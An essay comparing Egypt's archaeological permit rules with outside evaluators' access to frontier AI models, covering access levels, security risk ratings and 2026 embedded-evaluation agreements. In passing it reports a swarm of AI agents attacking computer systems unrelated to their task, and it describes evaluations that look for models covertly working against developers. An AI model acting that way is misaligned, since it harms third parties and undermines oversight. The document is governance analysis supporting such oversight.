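# Egypt's excavation permits and division of finds as a model for outside access to frontier AI systems

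## Excavation permits and outside testing of AI models

Egypt requires a state permit, or concession, for all archaeological excavation on its territory. Each permit allows a university, museum or research institute to dig at one defined site for a limited time, and the state keeps everything found. When outside specialists ask to test the most capable AI models, the companies that build them must similarly decide whom to admit, how closely they may examine the models, who supervises them and what they may publish. Egypt has dealt with its version of these questions since the nineteenth century and now has detailed written rules. The terms for outside testing of AI models are recent and vary from company to company.

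### Missions and the bodies that license them

A team that works under a permit is called a mission. In July 2026 a Dutch mission in the Theban Necropolis, on the west bank of the Nile at Luxor, found the rock-cut tomb of a man named Paser, probably from the New Kingdom (1550–1069 BC), and the Egyptian ministry announced the find, according to Xinhua's *New Kingdom tomb discovered in Egypt's Luxor* (2026). Some missions are joint ventures, such as the one that an Egyptian official and the deputy director of the Shanghai Museum lead at Mit Rahina, the site of ancient Memphis. Its finds include a residential complex and a probable wine-making structure, according to Xinhua's *Egyptian-Chinese archaeological team announces new discoveries at ancient Memphis site* (2026). In April 2019 the antiquities minister put the number of missions at about 250, from 25 countries, with 80 of them Egyptian,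 according to Egypt Today (2019).

A mission surveys and digs for a season of a few weeks or months, records and conserves what it finds, moves the objects into guarded storerooms and writes reports. A state inspector accompanies it throughout. Ragab's *Foreign missions financing excavations for rights of scientific publishing* reports the terms as described by Mohammed Ismail, then the official in charge of foreign missions. The foreigners pay for the dig, typically €10,000 to €100,000 depending on its length, and get exclusive scientific publication rights for five years. Egypt keeps the objects and gets training for its staff.

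The Supreme Council of Antiquities (SCA) licenses excavations. It began as an antiquities authority that Sa'id Pasha, then Egypt's ruler, approved in 1858, according to the Ministry of Tourism and Antiquities' *About MoTA*. Histories in English usually call this authority the Antiquities Service. It became the Egyptian Antiquities Organization in 1971 and the SCA in 1994. Antiquities belonged to the Ministry of Culture until 2011, then had their own ministry, and have shared one with tourism since December 2019. According to the ministry, the SCA itself became the new antiquities ministry in 2011. The Theban Mapping Project's *Supreme Council of Antiquities* describes the SCA as technically a separate institution, which fits the current law better, since that law still gives the SCA its own board and powers.

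One of the SCA's two Permanent Committees must approve an excavation before anyone issues a permit. The first handles sites with Egyptian, Greek and Roman antiquities, and the second handles sites with Islamic, Coptic and Jewish antiquities. Each meets monthly, and at least a third of its members must be specialists from outside the ministry and the SCA. Sherif Fathy, the present minister, said on television in September 2026 that permits go to institutions, not individuals, and that the competent committee must approve each one, according to El Dostor's *وزير السياحة* (2026).

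### The law and the regulations

The People's Assembly's *Law No. 117 of 1983 Promulgating the Antiquities Protection Law* (1983) governs excavation permits. Parliament has since amended it, most importantly in 2010 and 2018. It makes antiquities public property, apart from religious endowments and some private holdings. Article 32 lets the SCA's board license scientific bodies and universities, Egyptian or foreign, to excavate specific sites for limited periods, once the Permanent Committee has approved and the SCA has checked the applicant's competence and funding. The holder cannot transfer the licence, but may study, draw, photograph and restore what it finds, and has the five-year publication right that Ismail described. Under Article 35, every object a mission discovers belongs to the state. The division of finds (partage), which gave excavators half under a law of 1912, lasted in a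 reduced form until the 2010 amendments.

The other commonly consulted text is the Supreme Council of Antiquities' *Regulations for Foreign Archaeological Missions*, a few pages of numbered rules on applications, inspectors, conservation and reports. It is undated, but good evidence dates it to 2002. It carries the name of Zahi Hawass, the Egyptologist who took over the council that year, and the heading of the Ministry of Culture, which was responsible for antiquities until 2011. Its "New Policies" include a ten-year halt to new excavations between Giza and Abu Simbel, which covers most of the Nile valley south of Cairo. Hawass (2002), in *Shaking Up the Land of the Pharaohs*, announced the same halt for the same area in July of that year.

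It is less clear how new the rules were, because Hawass has given two accounts. In *Foreign expeditions in Egypt*, Hawass (2016) presents them as his own reform, a response to officials who had let students and untrained enthusiasts dig. In *Secrets from the Sand*, Hawass (2005) wrote that almost all of them had been "on the books for years" without anyone enforcing them, and that only two were new: publication in Arabic and the halt in Upper Egypt. He had a motive for each account, since in 2005 he was answering foreign archaeologists who complained that the rules were new, and in 2016 he was defending his record. The 2005 account is probably more reliable, because it is more specific and closer to the events, and it suggests that the change in 2002 was mostly in enforcement.

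The rules now in force are the Executive Regulations, which the culture minister issued under the amended law in July 2010 as Decision No. 712 of 2010 (Al Masry Al Youm, *Minister announces new antiquities guidelines*, 2010). They repeal any earlier decision that conflicts with them, and more than thirty of their articles deal with missions. They repeat much of the 2002 text, sometimes in softer form. The SCA once refused outright to let samples leave Egypt for analysis or to let new members join a mission after approval, but the Permanent Committee can now allow both. Missions must now apply six months ahead instead of three. The halt on new digs in the Nile valley has also lapsed. A commentary in Egypt Independent says it was suspended in 2015, and Hawass complained a year later that three expeditions had permission to work in Upper Egypt. The 2002 text is still useful as a compact record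 of what the SCA wanted from foreigners.

### Frontier models and the people who test them

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose model, usually a large language model, at or near the limit of current capability. In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a paper from the British defence institute RUSI, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) distinguish the model from the system around it. The model is the trained neural network, including its weights (the numbers adjusted during training). A system is that network plus an interface, safety filters and any other parts that make it a product. An evaluator is a person or organisation outside the developer that tests models or examines safety practices. Because the same model can be used in many systems with different risks, evaluators need to know whether they are being offered access to the model or to a system.

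Outside researchers need permission mainly for closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private. Anyone can download an open-weight model and examine it without asking.

Developers test their own models and have more access to them than any outsider. The case for outside testing is that a company rushing to release a product may overlook problems or judge its own work too kindly, and governments and customers can't easily tell. Outside evaluators check whether a model could help someone build a weapon or automate a cyberattack, look for deception and other covert behaviour, and try to break the model's safeguards. Some are independent organisations such as METR and Apollo Research. Others are government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute, which assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025.

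Hurel and colleagues explain at length why companies hesitate to give outsiders deep access. An outside evaluator could steal the weights, tamper with the model, learn to bypass its safeguards or lose a password. The paper is a good guide to what developers fear because Google supported the project and staff from frontier developers took part in the workshops behind it. Its severity ratings are indicative judgements from those discussions, not measurements of how often evaluators have caused such harm.

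How much an evaluator can learn, and how much damage a careless or dishonest one could do, both depend on the access level. There are three standard terms:

- **Black-box access** means sending queries and reading the answers, with little more than basic documentation. An evaluator might send a model a thousand requests for help with a cyberattack and count the refusals.
- **Grey-box access** adds a partial view of the inside, or some power to adjust it. An evaluator might fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a chosen set of examples, to find out whether the refusals were hiding a skill that the model still has.
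- **White-box access** opens up the weights, the internal activity, the training data and the development documents. An evaluator might search the training data for the questions in a published test, since a model that has already seen the answers will score well for the wrong reason.

The boundaries between these levels are loose. Hurel and colleagues put activations (the model's internal signals while it works) partly in the grey box and partly in the white, depending on how many the evaluator can see. Not every test needs the deepest level of access. Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, reviewed earlier studies and interviewed AI researchers. They found that lack of access often held research back, but that the access people needed varied greatly between research areas. The embedded evaluators of the 2026 pledges, who work inside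 a company much as an employee would, are also hard to classify, because they may see a great deal of how the company behaves without ever handling the weights.

Egypt also grants different levels of access. During the halt on new excavations in the Nile valley, missions could still apply to do surveys, restore monuments and copy inscriptions there, which allowed close study of the monuments without new digging.

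### How far the two cases correspond

Nobody appears to have published a comparison of the two practices. The pairings below are only inferences from the Egyptian rules and from current AI testing.

| | Excavation in Egypt | Testing of a frontier AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | The Egyptian state | The AI company |
| Licensor | The SCA, with the Permanent Committee's approval | Usually the same company, by contract |
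| Visitor | A mission from a university, museum or institute | An evaluator |
| Thing studied | A defined site and what lies in it | A model or system, sometimes also the company's safety practices |
| Output | Objects, records and publications | Test results, records and reports |
| Public interest | Preservation and knowledge of the past | Knowledge of whether a system is dangerous |

Despite the similarities, three differences limit how far outside testing of AI models can borrow from Egypt's permit system. The most serious is what the licensor has at stake in the result. Egypt owns the antiquities that missions study but did not make them, and no official loses face if the Dutch team decides that Paser, whose tomb it is studying, was a minor figure. An AI company licenses the study of its own product and often of its own conduct, and a bad result can delay a release or bring in a regulator.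 Egyptian officials have some exposure too, since a mission may find a neglected monument or a looted store, but most discoveries are good news for them. A rule that relies on the licensor's discretion is therefore less risky in Egypt than it would be in an AI company. For example, the 2010 regulations require a mission to get the SCA's approval before it announces a find. A company with the same power over evaluators could hold back the results that outsiders most need to hear.

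Objects also differ from findings in that only one party can hold an object at a time, which is why the division of finds caused such a long dispute. A company, an evaluator and a regulator can all hold the same test result without making anyone's copy less useful. Dividing the findings of an AI evaluation would therefore make little sense, but the parties must still settle who may read them and when. Egypt's present arrangement is closer to the AI case than the old one was, because five years of exclusive publication is a temporary right over knowledge. Copying also makes theft harder to reverse. Egypt can pursue a smuggled statue through foreign courts, with no time limit under its own law, and sometimes recovers it. Once someone has copied a model's weights, recovering one copy does nothing about the others.

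The balance of power also differs between the two cases. Egypt wrote its rules as the poorer party, facing foreign museums and universities with more money and, for much of the period, stronger governments behind them. According to the ministry, thousands of objects had left the country before any law existed to stop them. Egypt was still short of money much later. One official told Ragab that foreign missions had paid for all excavation during several years when tourism, and with it the ministry's income, had fallen. An AI company is usually far richer than the people who test its models, and they depend on its goodwill for the next invitation. The same rule can therefore have the opposite effect. The Permanent Committee may reject an application without giving reasons, which helps a hard-pressed authority turn away a well-connected applicant. An AI company could use the same clause to avoid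 scrutiny without explanation. Government institutes are a partial exception, since they have a state behind them. Egypt also had the law and the land on its side, and under Article 37 the SCA can still bar a foreign museum from excavating for at least five years if a member of its team takes part in an antiquities crime. An independent evaluator has no comparable power over an AI company.

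## Who can grant access

An excavator in Egypt needs the state's permission, and the state's right to give or refuse it rests on two separate grounds. First, the state owns antiquities and new finds (Articles 6 and 35), so a mission that asks to dig is asking the owner. Second, the state controls digging itself, because Article 5 of the People's Assembly's law makes the SCA responsible for research and excavation on all land, whoever owns it.

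A farmer who suspects there is a tomb under his field can't license a university to excavate it. If he finds one by accident, he must report it, and within three months the SCA has to remove it, start expropriating the land or register the tomb where it stands. Compensation for expropriated land excludes the value of any antiquities in it. Anyone who finds a movable antiquity by chance must notify the authorities within 48 hours, or the law treats him as holding it without a licence. The SCA may pay a reward for important finds, which gives people some reason to report them. Even the few private owners of antiquities need the SCA's written approval to part with a piece and can never let it leave the country.

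Under Article 31, the SCA also consults defence and security bodies about excavations, and Article 20 requires the defence ministry's opinion before anyone gets a licence to alter a site in a strategic military area. The applicant still deals with only one licensing body, which collects the other opinions. By contrast, an evaluator who wants to run the same test at four AI companies has to negotiate four contracts.

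The two Egyptian grounds for granting permission suggest different answers for AI. If permission follows from ownership, the company is the natural one to grant access, because it owns the model. Article 5, however, lets a public body control an activity on someone else's property, so it is the more useful precedent for anyone who thinks that companies should not make the final decision. But the SCA's authority over the farmer's field is easier to justify because the state also claims what lies under it, and hardly anyone proposes that the state should own model weights. A regulator would have to justify its access by the danger to other people, as bank and factory inspectors do.

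### The pledges of September 2026

Evaluators already worked with the leading developers under contract before September 2026, but *Will the AI labs let inspectors in?* (Ough, 2026) described the arrangements as limited, precarious and often remote.

Two events that summer and autumn put pressure on the companies. A swarm of OpenAI's AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A researcher named Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and warned that AI could cause human extinction. Anthropic's chief executive responded on 12 September with *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). It proposed that every frontier company give "ongoing, employee-like access" to a team of outside evaluators, and committed Anthropic to doing so at once, whatever its competitors did. The evaluators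 would check whether the company kept to its safety practices, report incidents, and help assess its finished models and how it trains them. They would have desks, access badges and the right to publish key findings without editorial control.

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, and Elon Musk, whose company xAI has merged with SpaceX, both expressed support for the plan within hours. Altman also promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Nine days later, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a paper from the AI governance research institute GovAI, treated employee-like access as something chief executives had committed to. That overstates Musk's commitment, because supporting a rival's plan is much weaker than promising to carry it out.

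Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks, a comparison that drew the sharpest criticism. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argued that METR, the evaluator Amodei had named, was too small and too close to Anthropic to restrain it, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR had there. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thought METR would probably have to withdraw if the independence rules for accountants applied to it.

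The complaints about size and social ties are specific to METR, and more money or different staff could resolve them. Revocable access is a problem for any evaluator who enters by invitation, whereas a bank can't dismiss a government supervisor. Amodei did ask governments to require embedded evaluators, but he was asking them to make other frontier companies match what Anthropic was doing voluntarily. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asked whether the industry should police itself at all, and pointed out that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A reader could accept that Amodei is sincere and still think a company in that position is poorly placed to choose its own inspectors.

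### The White House Accord and Anthropic's evaluators

On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of the leading companies agreed to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence at a White House meeting. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that six firms had signed the voluntary accord. It covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia attended, and the White House was considering whether to make the commitments legally binding.

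The important commitment for outside access is that companies will partner with "independent external auditors or evaluators", in the words of Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). This is much looser than Altman's promise, since a company could probably comply by hiring a firm to review its paperwork once a year. It also leaves open who counts as an auditor. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) wrote of a "giant loophole" in the deal and asked who audits the AI auditors. The question is fair, though Desai's own firm sells accredited AI assurance and would gain from stricter rules on who may do the work.

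On 15 October, less than five weeks after Amodei's essay, Anthropic announced that it had begun to give a METR team employee-like access. The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices, according to *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026). Anthropic was also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and with the consultancy Accenture. It was in early talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face.

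The first results came within weeks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far Anthropic's own models were speeding up its research. METR was free to state its main conclusions about risk, although Anthropic redacted most of the evidence behind them. NPR reported that the assessment made people in the field worry about how close the top developers are to having AI build more powerful AI on its own, and that some of them called for new regulation. An invited evaluator can therefore publish findings that are awkward for the host. But one report on a company that wanted to prove a point is weak evidence of what would happen under worse conditions.

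### OpenAI's agreements of November 2026

OpenAI took longer and offered less. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that on 22 September the company published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors, including time to fix problems before publication. The agreements followed on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce.

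| Assessor | Subject | Announced scope |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data and monitoring records |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models, to monitor and debug training | Embedded researchers whose findings go mainly to OpenAI's own staff |
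| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a second study, of monitoring, is provisional | Saved versions of the model from that run, with transcripts and monitoring records |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own alignment tests catch deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks from early December, with a handful of models |

(Reinforcement learning is training by trial and reward. Alignment is the question of whether a model pursues the aims its developers intended.)

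Some of the access is deep. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* lists access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, the raw text of models' reasoning, and a large number of transcripts from earlier training and testing. METR may set its own priorities within the training run it is studying. Mowshowitz (2026), however, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought Goodfire's assignment looked much like contract work for OpenAI, since the main readers are OpenAI's researchers.

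The same terms show how much control the licensor keeps. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. OpenAI must also approve each person Transluce sends. At Apollo Research, evaluators may speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

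Critics compared all this with Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the scopes were very narrow, that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Employees matter, she said, because "they tell you what you're missing." Mowshowitz was glad that the programme existed, since nobody had forced OpenAI to start it, but concluded that it did not meet Altman's promise. He also noted that OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House Accord and did not mention the pledge of 12 September.

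OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list, and can use a process to get official statements about what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said assessors were getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

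The critics are right that OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise. Transluce, which signed one of the agreements and has no reason to belittle it, wrote that its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. OpenAI's point about standards is partly true, but GovAI had published detailed recommendations eight weeks earlier. These included continuous assessment, whereas Apollo Research has four months and Transluce has six weeks. Keeping outsiders off Slack is easier to defend than the approved list, because staff write private things in messages, while the list lets OpenAI choose who gives evidence about it.

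The agreements may still lead to something better. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, though they have not settled the details. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) presents the work as only a step towards embedded evaluation, which is probably accurate. "Employee-like access" sounded definite in September but turned out to have no agreed meaning, so a pledge of access needs to list the systems, people and period it covers.

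### What the law adds

The European Union has a power that resembles Egypt's Article 5. Under Article 91 of the EU AI Act (2024), the European Commission can demand documents and information from the provider of a general-purpose AI model. Article 92 allows its AI Office to evaluate the model if those documents are not enough to establish whether the provider is complying, or to investigate a risk serious enough to affect the Union as a whole. The Commission may appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. It can require access to the model through its programming interface or other technical means, including source code. A provider that refuses can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act allows the Commission to enforce these rules from August 2026.

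This right of entry does not depend on the company's goodwill. But it is designed for investigations and requires preliminary steps before anyone sees a model, so it would not let a team work inside a company for a year. The Act also does not cover research and testing on a model before it reaches the market, so a model that a company uses only in-house is a difficult case. GovAI argues for embedded assessment on the grounds that much of the danger now depends on how developers use their models internally, where the European power looks weakest.

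The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) deals more directly with outside evaluators. Companies can sign it to show how they comply with the Act, but signing is voluntary, and Meta declined in 2025. Signatories commit to having adequately qualified independent external evaluators test their most capable models for the most serious risks. A company may skip the outside test if the model is similarly safe to one it has already assessed, or if it searched early and found nobody qualified, in which case it must allow for the extra uncertainty. After release, signatories also commit to giving an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to the model, including to versions with few safeguards. The company still chooses the evaluators and makes the first judgement of what is adequate. The Code therefore makes it harder for a signatory to refuse all evaluators, but it doesn't give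 any particular evaluator a right to access.

The United States has no federal law that gives outside evaluators access to frontier models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to report how far outside evaluators took part in their risk assessments, but does not require developers to use any. Members of Congress have put forward three larger proposals, which Transformer described in "The strongest AI bills yet" (December 2026). Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, arrange evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act goes furthest on access because it would place government evaluators inside the companies. It is a discussion draft with one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Any bill that has not passed when the new Congress meets in January 2027 will have to be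 reintroduced.

Not all the companies oppose this. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) included embedded evaluators among five principles for federal legislation. The others were risk assessments, testing and auditing, limits on how fast AI may improve itself, and a slower pace of development generally. Amodei's company, Anthropic, already has evaluators in its offices, so the proposal would burden it less than its competitors. That is a reason to read any such bill closely, but it doesn't make the idea wrong.

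### Company, regulator or accrediting body

Three kinds of organisation could plausibly grant access. The company can keep deciding whom to admit. A regulator can decide, as the SCA does for excavations. An independent body can accredit evaluators, as professional bodies qualify accountants, and companies can agree to admit anyone it accredits. The ratings below are judgements based on the evidence above, because nobody has tried all three on the same model.

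| | Company | Regulator | Accrediting body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict of interest | Severe, since its own product is under examination | Lower, though governments also buy and promote AI | Depends on who pays for it |
| Expertise | Best on its own systems | Has to recruit or borrow it | Good on methods, weaker on any one company's systems |
| Speed | Weeks | Months, and longer if a law must pass first | Slow to set up, quick afterwards |
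| Security | Keeps everything on its own premises | Good if it works on site, worse if it takes copies | Can vet evaluators but guards nothing itself |

Letting companies grant access already works to some extent. Anthropic took less than five weeks to go from promising access to having a team on site, and OpenAI took about nine, whereas an Egyptian mission has to apply six months ahead. A company also knows where the evidence is and can widen the scope partway through without asking anyone. It can keep the weights on its own machines, which addresses many of the fears that Hurel and colleagues recorded among developers. But the company has a conflict of interest, and speed does little to fix that, because a company that can admit an evaluator in five weeks can probably remove one even faster.

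A regulator's main advantage is that it can reach companies that would never volunteer. When access is voluntary, the public learns most about the developers with the least to hide, or at least the most confidence, and the dangerous systems may belong to others. A regulator could also require the same access from every company, which would make their results comparable.

Lack of expertise, the usual objection to letting governments grant access, is less of an obstacle than it was, since the UK's AI Security Institute has tested dozens of models and the AI Act lets the Commission bring in outside experts. Governments' motives are harder to dismiss as a concern. A government might have reason to overlook problems if it wants its national companies to win, or wants a dangerous capability for its own intelligence services. Egypt's law has a mild version of this problem, because when the defence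 ministry gives its opinion on work in a strategic area, an archaeologist has little way to tell a military reason from a pretext.

Accreditation would establish only who is qualified to be given access. A starting point is AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for the minimum conditions under which evaluators should work, which Transluce will use to document what OpenAI allowed. If a respected accreditor had approved a team, a company would find it embarrassing to reject that team as unqualified. Evaluators also wouldn't have to prove their qualifications to each developer separately. But an accreditor can't make an unwilling company grant access, and if the companies or the evaluators fund the accreditor, Desai's question applies to it too.

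An accrediting body, the company and a regulator are each inadequate alone, but their weaknesses differ enough that it makes sense to split the job. An accrediting body could decide who is eligible. The company is best placed to arrange the visit and keep the material secure, so it could do both. A regulator should have the power to overrule refusals, because the company's conflict of interest does the most harm there. Article 5 treats the farmer in roughly the same way, letting him keep his field but not decide whether anyone studies the tomb. This arrangement requires a regulator with legal powers, which the EU has for models on its market and the United States does not.

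Until it does, a contract can supply a weaker substitute. Under Transluce's agreement, a dispute about access goes first to a contact at OpenAI, then to its executives and to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can also approach the committee directly, and the committee will receive the complete, unredacted findings. Egypt's Permanent Committee includes outside specialists and decides before digging starts, whereas OpenAI's committee is part of the foundation's own board and hears complaints about decisions the company has already made. Giving that committee, or a similar body with outside members, the first decision on contested requests would be a clear improvement, and a company could do this without a new law.

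Such a clause also needs a deadline. Under Article 22, the SCA has sixty days to give its opinion on a building next to a site in an inhabited area, and silence counts as refusal. Article 21, on changes to town plans, gives it three months, after which the matter can go to the minister for a decision. An evaluator's request to see a training run should follow Article 21, because a company could otherwise delay its answer until the model is on sale.

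## Choosing applicants and setting the limits of the work

A mission must pass two separate checks before it can dig in Egypt, one of its competence and one of its members' identities. The steps are clearest in the 2002 rules.

### Applying for an Egyptian permit

Under those rules the mission's director had to apply three months before the season, which has since become six. The application, in English, gave the dates of the season and the nationality and position of every team member, with a CV for each and a survey map of the site. The Supreme Council of Antiquities expected everyone on the team to belong to a recognised institution, and it refused anyone who was not a professional in the field and any director without good field experience.

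These requirements mainly protect the site. Excavation destroys the layers it studies, so nobody can go back and correct an amateur's mistake. The affiliation requirement probably has a second purpose, since the SCA can refuse a university its next permit but has little power over a private person who has left Egypt. The requirements exclude skilled amateurs and scholars without a post. Graduate students can't hold a concession either, although they can get permission to study or do research at a site through their advisor.

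Each member of a mission also needs a separate security clearance. Applicants had to give their date of birth, nationality, religion, position and institution, and submit a copy of their passport, five photographs and a fee of 10.50 Egyptian pounds. New York University and Columbia University's mission at Amheida, in the Dakhla Oasis, used the Supreme Council of Antiquities' *Investigation Form for Foreigners Working with the Antiquities Services*, on which members also listed their earlier visits to Egypt, their address there and any wages. Hardly anything on the form concerns archaeology. Clearance protects the state rather than the monuments, and it can exclude a good archaeologist for reasons unrelated to the dig. A presidential decree of 1998 also restricted access to large areas near the borders and the Red Sea coast, even for research.

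The SCA could ask at any time where a mission's money came from. The answer would help it spot a team that could not afford to finish, or one whose backers traded in antiquities. The question would be awkward mainly for missions whose donors wanted to stay anonymous.

Work could begin only after the Permanent Committee had accepted the application, every member had clearance and the mission had signed a contract with the SCA. To renew the contract, the mission had to apply again and meet the same conditions.

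### What the permit limits

Article 33 of the antiquities law requires a permit to state the boundaries of the site, the period, the minimum amount of work and the securities the holder must deposit.

The boundaries protect neighbouring ground and other missions' sites. The minimum amount of work prevents a museum from holding a promising site for years, doing almost nothing there and keeping everyone else out. A deposit gives the SCA something to claim if a mission causes damage or abandons the work, though it favours rich institutions. Article 32 bans the transfer of permits, which prevents a well-qualified university from obtaining one and handing it to a team that the SCA would have refused.

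The 2002 rules were stricter still, limiting a mission to one site at a time and normally one season a year. A team member could not get a separate concession inside the mission's own site, which prevented rivalry on the same ground but made it harder for a junior archaeologist to become a director. Samples had to go to the SCA's laboratory or another approved Egyptian one. This kept ancient material in the country and gave Egyptian laboratories work, but ruled out any method that no Egyptian laboratory offered, along with the specialists who relied on it. The SCA has since relaxed this rule.

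The ten-year halt on new concessions between Giza and Abu Simbel, which affected the most people, allowed new excavations only in the Delta and the Western and Eastern Deserts. *Tampering with Egypt’s antiquities*, a commentary in Egypt Independent, defends the halt. It says foreign missions preferred Upper Egypt because they were more likely to make a famous discovery there, while the Delta was harder and more expensive to dig. It adds that when missions left, Egypt had to use its limited means to restore and guard what they had uncovered, and that antiquities still in the ground could stay there until archaeologists had better technology. According to the commentary, the halt was due to renew automatically in 2012, which explains why it lasted more than ten years.

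These are good reasons to dig less, but the halt applied only to new concessions. Institutions that already had a site at Luxor could keep working there, while newcomers had to go to the Delta or the desert. The halt therefore protected established missions as well as untouched ground.

The argument for leaving a site to later archaeologists does not apply to AI models. A test does not have to change the model, and the company can run it again on a copy. Waiting is more likely to lose evidence, because developers replace their models quickly.

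### Choosing evaluators

An AI company can use most of the Egyptian paperwork with few changes. It needs to know who will do the work, what they have done before and how they will protect what they see. Hurel and colleagues recommend safeguards that include screening an evaluator's staff and assessing the evaluator's security before access begins. GovAI also suggests contractual cooling-off periods, which would delay an evaluator's move to a competitor. A company has no good reason to ask about applicants' religion. Whether to ask about nationality is a harder question, because theft by foreign states is one of the developers' main fears, but nationality is a poor predictor of who will steal.

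Egypt's rules contain little about independence. AI companies need stricter rules because evaluators depend on the companies' goodwill for further work. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, states that no frontier AI company should own or govern an embedded evaluator, do other significant business with it, or make its pay depend on its findings. The signatories also want companies to admit several organisations with different expertise, which would limit the damage if one turned out to be too accommodating. Egypt asks about funding when it chooses to, but AI evaluators should have to disclose their funding as a condition of entry.

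### How much access to give

The matrix that Hurel and colleagues published in May 2026 is the fullest attempt to say which kinds of access are dangerous. They consulted 39 experts, largely through three online workshops, and rated how much each of eight kinds of access contributes to each kind of harm. A high rating means that the access is a primary means of doing the harm, which would be much harder without it.

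| Kind of access | Risks with a high rating |
|---|---|
| Sending queries and reading answers | Bypassing the safeguards |
| Reading the model's internals | Theft of the model; accidental exposure |
| Changing the model's internals | Tampering; bypassing the safeguards; use of the model as a weapon; access that continues after permission ends |
| Configuration, such as the developer's standing instructions to the model | None |
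| Training data | Working out how to build a similar model; accidental exposure |
| Evaluation data and results | Accidental exposure |
| Connected tools and software | Access that continues after permission ends |
| Computing infrastructure | Stolen credentials; access that continues after permission ends |

Write access, which means being able to change the model's internals, ranked as the riskiest because someone could use it to alter how the model behaves. Queries and evaluation results ranked as the least risky overall, though a patient user can collect enough answers from queries to train an imitation of the model.

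The usual labels of black-, grey- and white-box access do not separate permission to read a model from permission to change it. Hurel and colleagues class fine-tuning, a form of write access, as grey-box. They took their access levels from *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026), which classes fine-tuning as white-box. An agreement that grants "grey-box access" could therefore leave unclear whether evaluators may fine-tune the model, the riskiest permission. The agreement should state what they may read and what they may change. A company can reduce the danger by having evaluators fine-tune a separate copy in a sealed environment. It can also set their credentials to expire automatically, which enforces a permit's end date better than anything the SCA can do.

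Charnock and colleagues treat access to the model as only one of three things that evaluators need. The others are information about the model and time. Their three levels combine the first two:

- **AL1** is black-box access with minimal information. It might suit a minor update, or a new model that poses little risk to society at large.
- **AL2** is grey-box access with substantial information, for a release that is significantly more capable than the last.
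- **AL3** is white-box access with comprehensive information. It might suit a step-change in capability, or a case where the decision to release the model depends on the result.

More access should mean fewer false negatives, where tests miss a model's dangerous ability. More time also helps evaluators avoid false alarms, because they can repeat a test that gave a strange result. In practice, they have had anywhere from no time before release to more than 20 working days. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A company could grant AL3, the deepest level of access, for three days and truthfully advertise it while making the work almost impossible. A permit should therefore fix the length of access as well as the level.

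Readers of an evaluation, by contrast, need to know how far to rely on its conclusions. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At the highest, the auditor could rule out any significant deception by the company. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends AAL-1, which it describes as the peak of current practice, for frontier AI in general. It recommends that the leading developers soon reach AAL-2, where auditors see more non-public information, take less on trust and examine the company as a whole. AAL-3 and AAL-4 were not yet feasible when the paper appeared in January 2026.

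That was two months before METR's first embedded assessment at Anthropic, so the description of current practice is already a little old. The distinction between access level and assurance is still useful, because an evaluator can have white-box access to a model and still rely on the company to say which model its staff use every day. The access level would then be high and the assurance low, and a report should state both.

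### Looking at a model before it is finished

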